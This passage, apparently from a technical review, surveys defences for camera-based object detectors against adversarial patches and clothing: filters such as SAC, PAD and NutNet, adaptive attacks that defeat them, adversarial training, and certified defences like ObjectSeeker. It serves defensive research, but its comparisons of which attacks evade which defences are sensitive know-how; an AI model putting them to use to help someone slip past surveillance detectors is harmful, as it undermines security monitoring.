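Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were harder to detect because they have less fine detail and so blend in. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They found instead that conspicuous patches are statistically similar to one another, while natural-looking ones differ more from the rest. A filter trained on one conspicuous patch may therefore detect another but miss a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog. The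 comparison covers only five attack methods, but it fits the results of retraining.

Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of APDE raised their AP by an average of 15.1 points. The gain averaged 9.6 points on five kinds of patch in the dataset and 28.7 on two kinds of clothing patch that it didn't include. Much of the second gain came from SAC, whose AP on one clothing patch rose from 4.2 to 71.3. Varied training examples therefore help with unfamiliar patches, but not reliably, since Ad-YOLO reached only 22.4 on that same clothing patch.

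### Filmed frames

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patch and filmed them with a phone, producing 540 frames at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles. As distance increased, the patches became less effective and average precision rose from about 60 to about 85. The filters did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the filters.

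Most filters that did well on digital images also did well here, but PAD did worse than many of the others. It found the patches but also often mistook people for patches and blacked them out. The experiment had only 18 frames for each type of patch, so it can't show how a filter performs on a particular patch at a particular distance.

Jing and colleagues had reported better results for PAD on 1,100 filmed images with nine printed patches. However, they compared it only with SAC and Jedi, and they chose images in which the attacks had worked relatively well. SAC did not change the detector's results in that test.

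Digital tests probably overstate how well PAD works. One of the two clues PAD uses is a difference in compression history between the patch and the rest of the image. This difference exists when researchers paste a patch into a photograph, but a camera that films a printed patch compresses the patch and its surroundings together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this clue may be weaker outdoors, and it was usually the more useful of the two in their digital tests.

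APRICOT, another set of filmed images, contains printed patches meant to make a detector report objects that aren't there. Liu and colleagues report that SAC cut the attack success rate (ASR) on APRICOT's 138 development photos from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photos to three. These counts are too small to establish how well SAC works. Jing and colleagues report almost the same final rate for PAD.

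### Attacks that take the filter into account

A filter that removes existing patches may fail against a patch designed to get past it, and adaptive attacks test for this. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued that defences that only hide the gradient give a false sense of security. The workaround described for SecVid, which treats the cleaning step as if it changed nothing, often defeats such defences. If the filter is itself a neural network, the attacker can also adjust the patch to fool the filter and the detector together.

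Liu and colleagues used this approach to test older filters as well as SAC. They placed patches at random positions in each image, using 100 × 100 pixel patches for COCO photographs and 75 × 75 pixel patches for overhead images from xView. The table gives mAP under attacks that ignored the filter and under attacks that took it into account.

| Filter | COCO, ordinary attack | COCO, adaptive attack | xView, ordinary attack | xView, adaptive attack |
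|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 37.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| Spatial smoothing | 38.1 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| LGS | 35.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| SAC | 45.0 | 44.0 | 23.6 | 23.0 |

LGS lost almost all its benefit on COCO, and on xView the detector did slightly worse with LGS than with no filter. SAC seemed to withstand the attack. Most of its robustness on COCO came from training the segmentation network on patches computed to fool it, which raised mAP under adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5. Completing the squares then raised mAP to 44.0.

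Later tests contradict SAC's result. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks bypass it easily. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, put several filters in front of an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. Under an adaptive version of the 2019 patch attack, AP was 55.5 both with and without SAC. It was 63.3 with LGS, 72.0 with Jedi and 82.1 with NAPGuard. Adding SAC also did not change the scores on clean images, so it probably masked nothing. The adaptive attack in SAC's original test may have kept producing the noisy patterns that SAC had learned to find.

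Zhang and colleagues propose their own filter, which blurs areas with unusually strong detail at several scales. With an adversarially trained detector, it reached an AP of 88.0 against the strongest of three attacks designed to defeat it. Without adversarial training, it reached only 58.8, so much of the protection came from the detector's training.

Adaptive attacks had little effect on PAD in the APDE tests, and DIFFender withstood them better than NutNet, which Lin and colleagues had described as robust to such attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resilience to the complexity of SAM, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Neither is a strong reason for confidence, because a better-designed attack might overcome both, as happened with frame shuffling in video classifiers.

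Jedi and Zmask should be harder to evade than LGS. An attacker has to reduce the patch's entropy to get past Jedi, or the strong activity it causes in the detector to get past Zmask. Either change tends to weaken the patch, whereas a patch can be smooth enough to get past LGS and still work.

### Cars and aerial images

APDE measures how well detectors find people when patches are present, so it doesn't cover vehicles or full-body camouflage. *PBCAT* (2025) calls patches the simplest kind of physical attack and notes that most defences target only these. Even a filter that located adversarial patterns perfectly would struggle with a fully camouflaged car, because masking the pattern would also mask most of the car. Zhang and colleagues found that most patch-removal filters gave little protection against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern.

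*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained SAC and a similar filter, PatchZero, on simulated vehicles in CARLA, with patches covering a quarter of a vehicle's bounding box. In its example images, both filters removed noisy patches but missed a mosaic patch that resembled the surroundings. SAC also covered so much of the picture that detection became harder.

Small objects are another difficulty. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on four collections of high-resolution driving images. With PAD, the attack success rate fell on two collections, from 60.0% to 57.3% and from 54.4% to 48.1%, but rose on the other two, from 38.4% to 50.7% and from 43.1% to 48.4%. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes masked buildings behind pedestrians instead. Surveillance footage also combines small objects with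 busy backgrounds.

The most relevant test is in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, August 2026). It used side-street footage that Du and colleagues had filmed from above, with patches digitally added to the cars' roofs. Wang, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on 780 images from the site and tested it on 63 others. The patch in the middle column was made using a detector without this fine-tuning, and the patch in the last column was made using the fine-tuned detector. The figures show the detector's average confidence for the cars, and the usual threshold for detection is 0.50.

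| Defence | No patch | Patch from another detector | Patch from the fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| PAD | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.30 or less |

PAD raised average confidence, but not back above the threshold. Confidence varied widely, so the detector found some of the cars. In one example, PAD masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed both cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smooth patches didn't stand out from surroundings such as construction sites. They report similar results for SAC and Jedi but give no figures.

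The attacker in the last column knew the detector but didn't take PAD into account, so an attack designed to beat both could be stronger. PAD's resilience in the APDE tests is therefore weak evidence that it would protect this kind of camera.

The same experiment shows that AP can stay high even when an attack succeeds. Without a filter, the stronger patch lowered AP only from 100 to 95, although average confidence fell to 0.14. The high AP scores in APDE may therefore overstate how often an alarm with a confidence threshold of 0.50 would go off.

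## Experiments with adversarial training of detectors

A developer can use adversarial training to make a detector itself withstand attacks, instead of putting a filter in front of it. The extra computing happens before installation, so it doesn't slow the detector on live video.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done as much damage as the limits allow:

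minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum covers every allowed perturbation δ

Here E is the average over the training images. Suppose detector A has an average loss of 0.2 on clean images and 3.0 under the worst allowed attack, while detector B has 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select A, but adversarial training selects B because its loss under attack is lower. Adversarial training can therefore reduce accuracy on clean images, a trade-off that *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes as a central theme in this research.

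No one can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so the software approximates it by moving the pixels along the gradient. If it takes ten such steps before each change to the weights, training needs about 11 times as much computation. *PBCAT* uses a cheaper method. One training step works as follows:

1. Add the current perturbations to a small batch of images.
2. Run the detector and compare its output with the true boxes to get the loss.
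3. Work backwards through the network once to get the gradient for both the weights and the pixels.
4. Change the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it, trimming any pixel change that exceeds its limit.

The software repeats this eight times on the same batch, so the perturbations grow stronger as the detector adapts. To keep the total computation about the same, it makes one-eighth as many passes through the dataset.

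### Many objects and several losses

Adversarial training is harder for detectors than for classifiers because detectors can fail in several ways on every object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical detector's loss into class, box position and objectness. A perturbation that makes the detector classify a car as a boat may barely shift the box. Training only on such perturbations may leave the detector vulnerable to ones that shift or remove the box.

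An early solution was to compute separate attacks on class and position, then train the detector on those that most increased the total loss. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that this improved accuracy under attack by 20% to 30%. It also notes that an attack on one part of the loss can harm the other.

Adversarial training with patches also requires choosing where to place them. One method for classifiers tries several positions at each step of the attack. With four extra positions, ten steps and ten objects in the image, it would need 500 passes through the network per weight update, compared with one for PBCAT.

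If every training patch sits in the middle of a car and its width is a fixed share of the bounding box, the detector can also work out the box from the patch without learning to find the car. PBCAT places patches at random positions within the box to prevent this, but their size still depends on the size of the box, so the detector may still use them to infer the box's size. If too many objects carry patches, the detector may also treat the patch as part of the object and report an object wherever it finds a patch.

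### How PBCAT works

PBCAT adds a square patch to about half of the labelled objects. Each side of the patch is about 28% of the diagonal of the object's bounding box, so in a box of 100 × 200 pixels, the patch is about 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 parts and keeps the 32 with the largest average gradients, where changes affect the loss most. It then perturbs the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 4 brightness steps out of 255.

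The faint perturbation is meant to prepare the detector for patterns that cover large areas, such as adversarial clothing. Training with larger patches did not achieve this. In a version with 16 parts, doubling the patch's width lowered AP against a clothing texture from 50.8 to 24.6, possibly because the patch hid too much of the object.

The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. The attacker had white-box access to each trained detector. The clean and patch tests used INRIA Person photographs, and the clothing tests used simulated people on real backgrounds.

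| Training | No attack | Patch | Clothing texture | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint changes | – | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered AP on clean photographs by less than one point and raised it a great deal under attack. Training on square patches alone did not help, even against patches. Most of the gain against the clothing texture came from choosing the 32 parts by their gradients. With parts chosen at random, AP against it was only 14.2.

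The paper reports an AP of 60.2 against the clothing texture in its main results but 63.3 in two comparisons of design choices, apparently for the same detector. This difference is too small to matter, but the result depends heavily on the settings. Keeping 30% of the parts gave an AP of 43.7 against the same texture, and keeping 70% gave 19.0. These comparisons used the same attacks as the main table, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others.

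PBCAT's results were also more favourable with Faster R-CNN than with FCOS or DN-DETR. With FCOS, it raised AP from 0.0 to 55.1 against the clothing texture but only from 53.9 to 58.0 against the patch. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised AP from 2.4 to 56.3 against the patch but only to 16.8 against the clothing texture.

The researchers left out YOLO detectors, which are common in surveillance. They argue that a detector needs to start from a feature-extracting network that has already been adversarially trained, and no such network was available for YOLO.

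An attacker without access to the PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN would find it much harder to fool than the ordinary version. Two kinds of patch computed on the ordinary detector reduced its average precision (AP) to 31.7 and 54.4, but the PBCAT-trained detector scored 90.9 and 86.3 against the same patches.

### Why patch removal does well in one test and badly in another

In the APDE benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that several patch-removal filters greatly improved detection. Results were much less favourable in the PBCAT comparison, where all ten defences that did not use adversarial training, including the filters, scored 6.0 or less against both kinds of clothing.

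The tests differ in how much the attacker knew and how much of the person the pattern covered. A third study, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate these causes. It tested many of the same filters on clothing computed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. The table compares AP in the three studies.

| Filter | Patches, attacker ignores filter (APDE) | Patch, attacker knows filter (PBCAT) | Clothing texture, attacker knows filter (PBCAT) | Clothing, attacker ignores filter (clothing study) |
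|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

For patches, the attacker's knowledge of the filter seems to explain much of the gap, at least for LGS and NAPGuard. The comparison is rough because APDE averages over 11 detectors and many patch types. Adversarial clothing defeats the filters even when the attacker doesn't account for them, so the large area it covers is probably enough to make them fail, as with a fully camouflaged car.

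A larger patch can do more damage when the attacker also knows about the defence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong activity inside the detector. Against a patch of the usual size, FNC kept AP above 53 even when the attacker knew about it. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide, AP stayed above 60 if the attacker did not know about FNC, but an attacker who did know removed its entire benefit.

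APDE is therefore a reasonable guide to a filter's performance against someone who prints an existing patch, but it gives little indication of how the filter would perform against someone who designs clothing or a patch to defeat it.

Filters can still be useful alongside adversarial training. Zhang, Chang and colleagues found that their blurring filter worked much better with an adversarially trained detector. They explain that the filter removes strong patterns, which pushes the attacker towards fainter ones that the trained detector is better at resisting.

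### Clothing designed to defeat a trained detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also attacked a Faster R-CNN trained on faintly altered images, apparently the same model that scored 30.5 and 39.6 in the PBCAT comparison. Their attack could set the colour of every point on the clothes, and the design didn't need to repeat a pattern or resemble ordinary camouflage. They had the clothes made and filmed two people turning in circles in them. They counted an attack as successful if the detector found no person with a confidence above 0.5 and a sufficiently accurate box.

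| Clothes designed to fool | AP of trained detector in simulation | ASR on trained detector, filmed | ASR on ordinary detector, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 62.7 | 5.5% | 96.1% |
| Trained detector | 6.0 | 76.6% | 68.0% |
| Both, and one with FNC | 11.1 | 64.8% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training worked very well against clothes designed for the ordinary detector but badly against clothes designed for the adversarially trained one. The last row is the most worrying for a defender because one outfit fooled both detectors most of the time. However, the attacker had designed that outfit using the same adversarially trained detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the outfit would work on another detector trained separately.

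PBCAT was not among the nine defences in this study. Its scores of 60.2 and 56.4 come from attacks with tighter limits on the pattern, so they may overstate how well it would withstand the attack used here.

The filmed results also raise doubts about *PBCAT*'s argument that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually weaken when printed. *PBCAT* adds only four videos, in which the trained detector found the person in most frames. In the clothing study, Jedi had the highest AP of any defence in simulation (17.2) against the outfit designed for several detectors, but the same outfit fooled it in 87.5% of filmed frames, and four other defences did better on film.

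Distance could be a particular problem in surveillance. As people moved further from the camera, the clothes became less effective against every defence except Jedi and adversarial training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the adversarial training result to the trained detector's weakness on small objects.

### Training on attacks prepared in advance

PBCAT recomputes its perturbations as the detector learns. Other researchers have tried training on a collection of attacks prepared in advance, which is easier to add to existing software, but those attacks do not adapt to the detector as it changes.

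In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) computed patches against YOLOv10, trained the detector on those patches, and repeated the process with the newly trained detector. They called the patches from later rounds "higher-order". In separate runs, they added one or three patches per round and trained on either the newest patches or all the patches so far.

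When detectors were trained on only the newest patches, with three patches per round, each new detector handled the previous round's patches worse than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches solved this problem, and later detectors were generally more robust, but new patches still reduced their performance. In the simplest run, patches lowered AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares of the same size did, and by up to 16 points. AP on clean images hardly changed.

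The exchange also helped the attacker. In the runs that kept earlier patches, later patches tended to work better against 21 ordinary YOLO detectors, though the trend was uneven. Bayer and colleagues stopped after a few rounds because each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute, so they could not tell whether either side would eventually win.

The paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough. This applies more to training with fixed patches than to methods like PBCAT. The training patches also measured 75% to 90% of the box's shorter side, compared with 50% in the main tests, which may have weakened the defence.

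A larger collection of patches might cover more of a detector's weaknesses. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster way to build one, called incremental patch generation, which computes each patch from a small random sample of images and uses it as the starting point for the next. This method produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, whereas the usual method took 49.4 hours to produce one. Its average attack success rate (ASR) was lower, at 60.0% compared with 66.9%.

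Lee and colleagues then trained YOLOv5 on images with 50 adversarial patches. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 62.1% to 16.2% on patches from the training set, but only to 58.8% when they computed new patches against the trained detector. They describe this as a significant improvement in the detector's inherent robustness, but a drop of 3.3 percentage points is small. These rates also count objects that the detector would miss anyway. Even patches of random noise had an ASR of 52.5% before adversarial training.

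The result for familiar patches is doubtful too. The trained detector had an mAP of 75.5 on images with these patches, compared with 46.8 on clean images. A patch should not make detection easier, so the test probably used images from the detector's training set.

Winter and colleagues studied perturbations of the whole image instead of patches. They retrained YOLOv3 on attacked photographs from PASCAL VOC. The EBAD attack is designed to change an object's class, while OSFD causes errors of any kind. The table shows mAP, and its EBAD results are for a strong version of the attack.

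| YOLOv3 retrained on | No attack | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on a mixture of attacks worked nearly as well against each attack as training on that attack alone. The strength of the attacks used in training mattered as well as their variety. A detector trained on a much weaker version of EBAD scored only 39.3 against the strong version. Including clean images in the training set did more harm than good. In one case, replacing three-quarters of the attacked images with clean ones raised the score on clean images by two points but cut mAP under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

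These results probably measure robustness against an attacker who doesn't know about the retraining. The researchers seem to have computed the test attacks on the original YOLOv3, and the detector retrained on OSFD scored slightly higher under one weak attack (73.9) than on clean images (73.5). Attacks computed on the retrained detector itself would be a much harder test.

A more modern detector may provide similar protection without retraining. Winter and colleagues tested DINO against attacks computed on older detectors. Most of these attacks reduced its mAP by less than 5%, but OSFD reduced it by between 15% and 40%. They did not test attacks computed on DINO itself.

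### The cost of training

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes only. A company that sells detectors could manage this, but it is a lot of computing for the operator of a few cameras. The 44 hours also exclude the earlier adversarial training of the feature-extracting network, which other researchers had already done.

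Preparing attacks in advance can take just as much computing time. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on one graphics card, or about 12 hours for 1,000 images. A developer who switches detectors would have to repeat most of this work, since attacks computed on the old detector may be too weak to train the new one.

### Vehicles, traffic and aerial footage

Very few researchers have tested adversarial training on vehicles or traffic. PBCAT training used all 80 COCO classes, including cars, buses and trucks. It raised mAP over all classes from 18.4 to 37.8 against small patches, but the paper reports separate results only for people.

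*REAP* (2022) reports the most encouraging traffic result. It digitally added patches to more than 14,000 road signs in real driving scenes. The patches fooled an ordinary detector on fewer than 28% of signs and an adversarially trained one on 1%. Adversarial training lowered mAP on clean images by about five points. The result may not carry over to cars, because road signs are flat and usually face the camera. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists another method, Meta Adversarial Training, with a best score of 47% on a traffic-light dataset.

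Wang and colleagues, working with aerial footage, found that adversarial training by fine-tuning was "highly unstable" and gave bad results in every test, though they give no figures. They had only 780 training images from their side-street camera, while PBCAT used 118,287. Most operators adapting a detector to their own site would have a dataset closer in size to the side-street one.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, ARMOR, puts patches of random noise on the cars during training and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes. Training is simpler and more stable because it doesn't require computing attacks. Blacking out the background produced most of the benefit, but it also made the detector report many nonexistent cars in ordinary images. A final round of training that included ordinary images corrected this.

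The table shows average confidence in the cars. The toy cars tested the effect of motion blur.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, patch designed for the detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Drone over car park, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone over car park, patch designed for the detector | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Real cars, printed patch from another detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |
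| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch from another detector | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This is the best evidence so far that retraining can protect a vehicle detector, and it includes tests with printed patches on real cars. But the average score was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would fall below the usual threshold of 0.50 and go undetected. The strongest of several variations of the attack lowered the average to 0.48. The toy-car test suggests that ARMOR can make fast-moving cars harder to detect even without an attack.

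None of these experiments tested an adversarially trained detector on a car covered in adversarial camouflage. The clothing results are the closest evidence, and they suggest that a pattern covering most of the car would be much harder to resist than a roof patch.

Tests on surveillance video are also scarce. In *Adversarial Robustness in Video Surveillance*, Aljaberi (2025) tested a YOLO detector on footage that included VIRAT, but added a tracker that kept updating the detector instead of using adversarial training. The strongest attacks cut accuracy from 92% to less than 5% in some cases, and Aljaberi recommends adversarial training as a next step.

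## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A defence that withstands every attack in a test can still fail against a new one, as several patch filters did. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The proof usually applies to one object in one image. For example, a certificate might guarantee that no single square patch covering 1% of the picture can stop the detector from finding at least part of a particular car. Checking this requires the car's true position, so researchers certify objects in labelled test sets and report the share that pass. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that give an image several labels, also uses certification only for evaluation. An operator watching live video therefore doesn't know which cars have the guarantee, and knows roughly what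 share do only if the footage resembles the test images.

A proof covers only attacks within its stated limits. One that covers faint pixel changes does not protect against a poster, and even one that covers posters does not protect against an intruder who replays old footage. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that such proofs do not yet make a model secure.

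### Taking the median of many noisy copies

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method, median smoothing, makes 2,000 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the detector on all of them. It then takes the median of each box coordinate, because a few extreme outputs barely move a median but can shift a mean a long way.

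Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, and let ε be the largest perturbation allowed. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. After any allowed attack, the median stays between these two percentiles of the outputs for the clean image's noisy copies:

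Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

If the perturbation is half the size of the noise, these are Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, or the 31st and 69th percentiles. For the left edge of a car's box, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let v be the 31st percentile, so that 31% of the clean image's noisy copies put the edge at v or further left.
2. The attack shifts the centre of the noise by half a standard deviation. For bell-shaped noise, a shift that small can raise the probability of an outcome from Φ(−0.5) to at most Φ(0), or from 31% to 50%. This holds for any detector, because it depends only on the noise.
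3. At most half of the attacked copies can therefore put the edge at v or further left, so the median can't move to the left of v.
4. The same argument stops the median from moving to the right of the 69th percentile.

The software then looks for the worst box that these limits allow. Suppose a car's true box is 100 × 50 pixels, the median box matches it, and each edge can move by up to 5 pixels. The software tries all 16 combinations of extreme edge positions. The worst is a 90 × 40 pixel box inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.72. This is above the usual requirement of 0.5, so the position is certified. The class label must also stay the same between its two limits.

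The detector may return a different number of boxes for each noisy copy, and in a different order. To handle this, Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort them by location. Any remaining mismatch spreads out the outputs and weakens the guarantee.

On COCO, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP from 48.7 to 31.9 without an attack, and the guaranteed AP was only 4.2. For Faster R-CNN, the guaranteed AP was 1.5. The guaranteed values are minimums, and actual performance under attack may be much better. An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 lowered its recall by only 1.1%, but the attack took just 20 steps, and a stronger one might have lowered it further.

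The guarantee also covers only tiny changes. The experiment used σ = 0.25 and a limit of ε = 0.36, with colour values between 0 and 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is almost five times the limit, and a printed patch is also far above the limit.

### Blanking part of the picture

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, designed a certified defence against patches that hide objects. It works in four steps:

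1. Divide the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line, make one copy with everything on one side blanked out and another with the other side blanked out.
2. Run an ordinary detector on the original image and on all 120 copies.
3. Discard a box from a blanked copy if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it.
4. Merge similar boxes among those that remain, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

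If a patch lies entirely to the left of a line, blanking everything left of that line removes the patch. The attacker then has no influence over the detector's output on that copy of the image. If the detector finds the visible part of the car in that copy, the proof only has to show that the later steps can't discard that detection.

Suppose the car's true box covers 5,000 pixels. On the patch-free copy, the detector draws a box of 3,000 pixels, with 2,800 inside the true box and 200 outside. If step 3 keeps this box, merging can only enlarge it. If step 3 discards it, a "car" box from the original image must cover more than 1,800 of the discarded box's pixels. At most 200 of those are outside the true box, so more than 1,600 are inside. In both cases, the output includes a "car" box that covers at least 32% of the true box.

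The attacker can still influence the size of that box. A false "car" box covering the whole picture would satisfy the guarantee because it also covers the car. It would trigger a vehicle alarm but wouldn't help a tracker follow the car.

The proof assumes there is only one patch. With one patch at the top left, another at the bottom right and a car between them, any single line that removes both patches also removes the car. The patch can have any shape or size, as long as enough of the car stays visible after blanking. The defence doesn't require either to be known in advance, but researchers must specify both when they calculate how many objects are certified.

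To defend against two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined pairs of masks. They certified 5.1% of objects in 200 images against patches touching the object. Because they checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, this figure is an estimate, not a full guarantee.

### How many objects the proof covers

ObjectSeeker's forerunner, *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), guarantees that it will either find part of a certified object or raise an alert. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. Each part of the second network processes only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of its estimates. If this network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

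The table shows the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with the YOLOR detector. KITTI is a set of street images taken from a car. Without an attack, the detector was set to find 80% of objects in VOC and KITTI and 60% in COCO.

| Position of patch | Defence | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 41.5% | 82.3% |
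| Far from the object | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 13.7% | 24.2% |
| Close to the object | ObjectSeeker | 46.7% | 28.8% | 48.9% |
| Close to the object | DetectorGuard | 25.1% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Touching the object | ObjectSeeker | 18.0% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Touching the object | DetectorGuard | 12.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker certifies many more objects than DetectorGuard, and its guarantee includes the class label, which DetectorGuard's does not. DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 0.2% of clean KITTI images, which would amount to 216 an hour at 30 frames a second.

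The rows for patches touching the object are the most relevant to patches placed on cars, and in those rows ObjectSeeker certified only about one KITTI object in ten. These figures are generous because an object counts as certified if the box covers any part of it. Averaging over stricter requirements lowered the VOC figure from 18.0% to 4.35%.

Distant vehicles would be especially hard to certify. With 30 lines each way, the lines in a 1920 × 1080 frame are about 62 pixels apart horizontally and 35 vertically. A car 50 pixels wide and 25 high can fit between these lines, so any copy that removes a patch on the car also removes the rest of the car. More lines would help but would require more detector runs.

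### Certified defences against patch filters

Zheng and colleagues also compared certified defences with uncertified filters in their 2025 benchmark. The table shows AP for detecting people under the T-SEA attack with one patch.

| Defence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 86.1 |

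NutNet clearly did better against these patches. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since AP requires a fairly accurate box, while a box that covers only part of a person or is much too large can still satisfy ObjectSeeker's guarantee.

Unlike NutNet and PAD, the certified defences guarantee a minimum number of detections. Suppose 100 cars carry known patches. A filter finds 87 of them, while a certified defence finds 69, including 18 with a certificate. A new patch designed to beat the filter might reduce its total to 40 or zero, and nobody would know until someone tried. No patch within the limits can reduce the certified defence's total below 18. NutNet is therefore the better choice against someone who prints an existing patch. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who can study the defence, but a minimum of 18 cars out of 100 is low.

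An operator might be able to add a filter and keep ObjectSeeker's guarantee, because the proof works with any detector, including one with a filter that cleans each blanked copy separately. The operator would have to measure the share of certified objects again, because the filter might remove parts of real objects.

Results with several patches are less clear. In the benchmark, a second patch barely changed ObjectSeeker's AP on YOLOv3, which was 68.9. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to remove patches, reports that ObjectSeeker did much worse when most images contained several patches. The benchmark may have used the larger set of masks for two patches, since Zheng and colleagues report that the computation required rose steeply with the number of patches.

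### Detector runs per frame

In its standard form, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per frame, or 3,630 times a second for video at 30 frames a second. Median smoothing needs 2,000 runs per frame, or 60,000 a second at the same frame rate. DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as an ordinary detector.

Xiang and colleagues ran ObjectSeeker at 25 frames a second by using 10 lines in each direction, shrinking the images to 640 pixels and splitting the work across eight graphics cards. This barely lowered the share of certified objects, apparently for patches far from the object. Shrinking the images to 320 pixels cut that share to 41.2%.

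Eight graphics cards for every camera would be hard to justify in a car park, but the same eight cards could check a frame from each of 50 cameras every two seconds. A car in view for ten seconds would then be checked about five times, and the system would detect it at least once if it were certifiable in any of those frames. Recorded footage is even easier to check because the processing doesn't have to keep up with the camera.

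### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Progress on certifying detectors has been slow. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) describe the field as "still at an early stage". They limit how much each layer of a detector can amplify a change to its input, a technique that can certify classifiers. On KITTI, this raised the mAP of the FCOS detector from 35.1 to 69.0 under one attack, and lowered it from 78.7 to 74.7 on clean images. But they did not restrict the final box calculation, and they offer no certificate. Box positions, overlap and non-maximum suppression make a proof harder.

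Another approach replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates the range of possible outputs. *VerifIoU* (2024) applied this to a model that finds a single runway, and left non-maximum suppression and YOLO detectors to future work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a cut-down YOLOv2 that processes images of 52 × 52 pixels, while a 1920 × 1080 frame has more than 750 times as many pixels.

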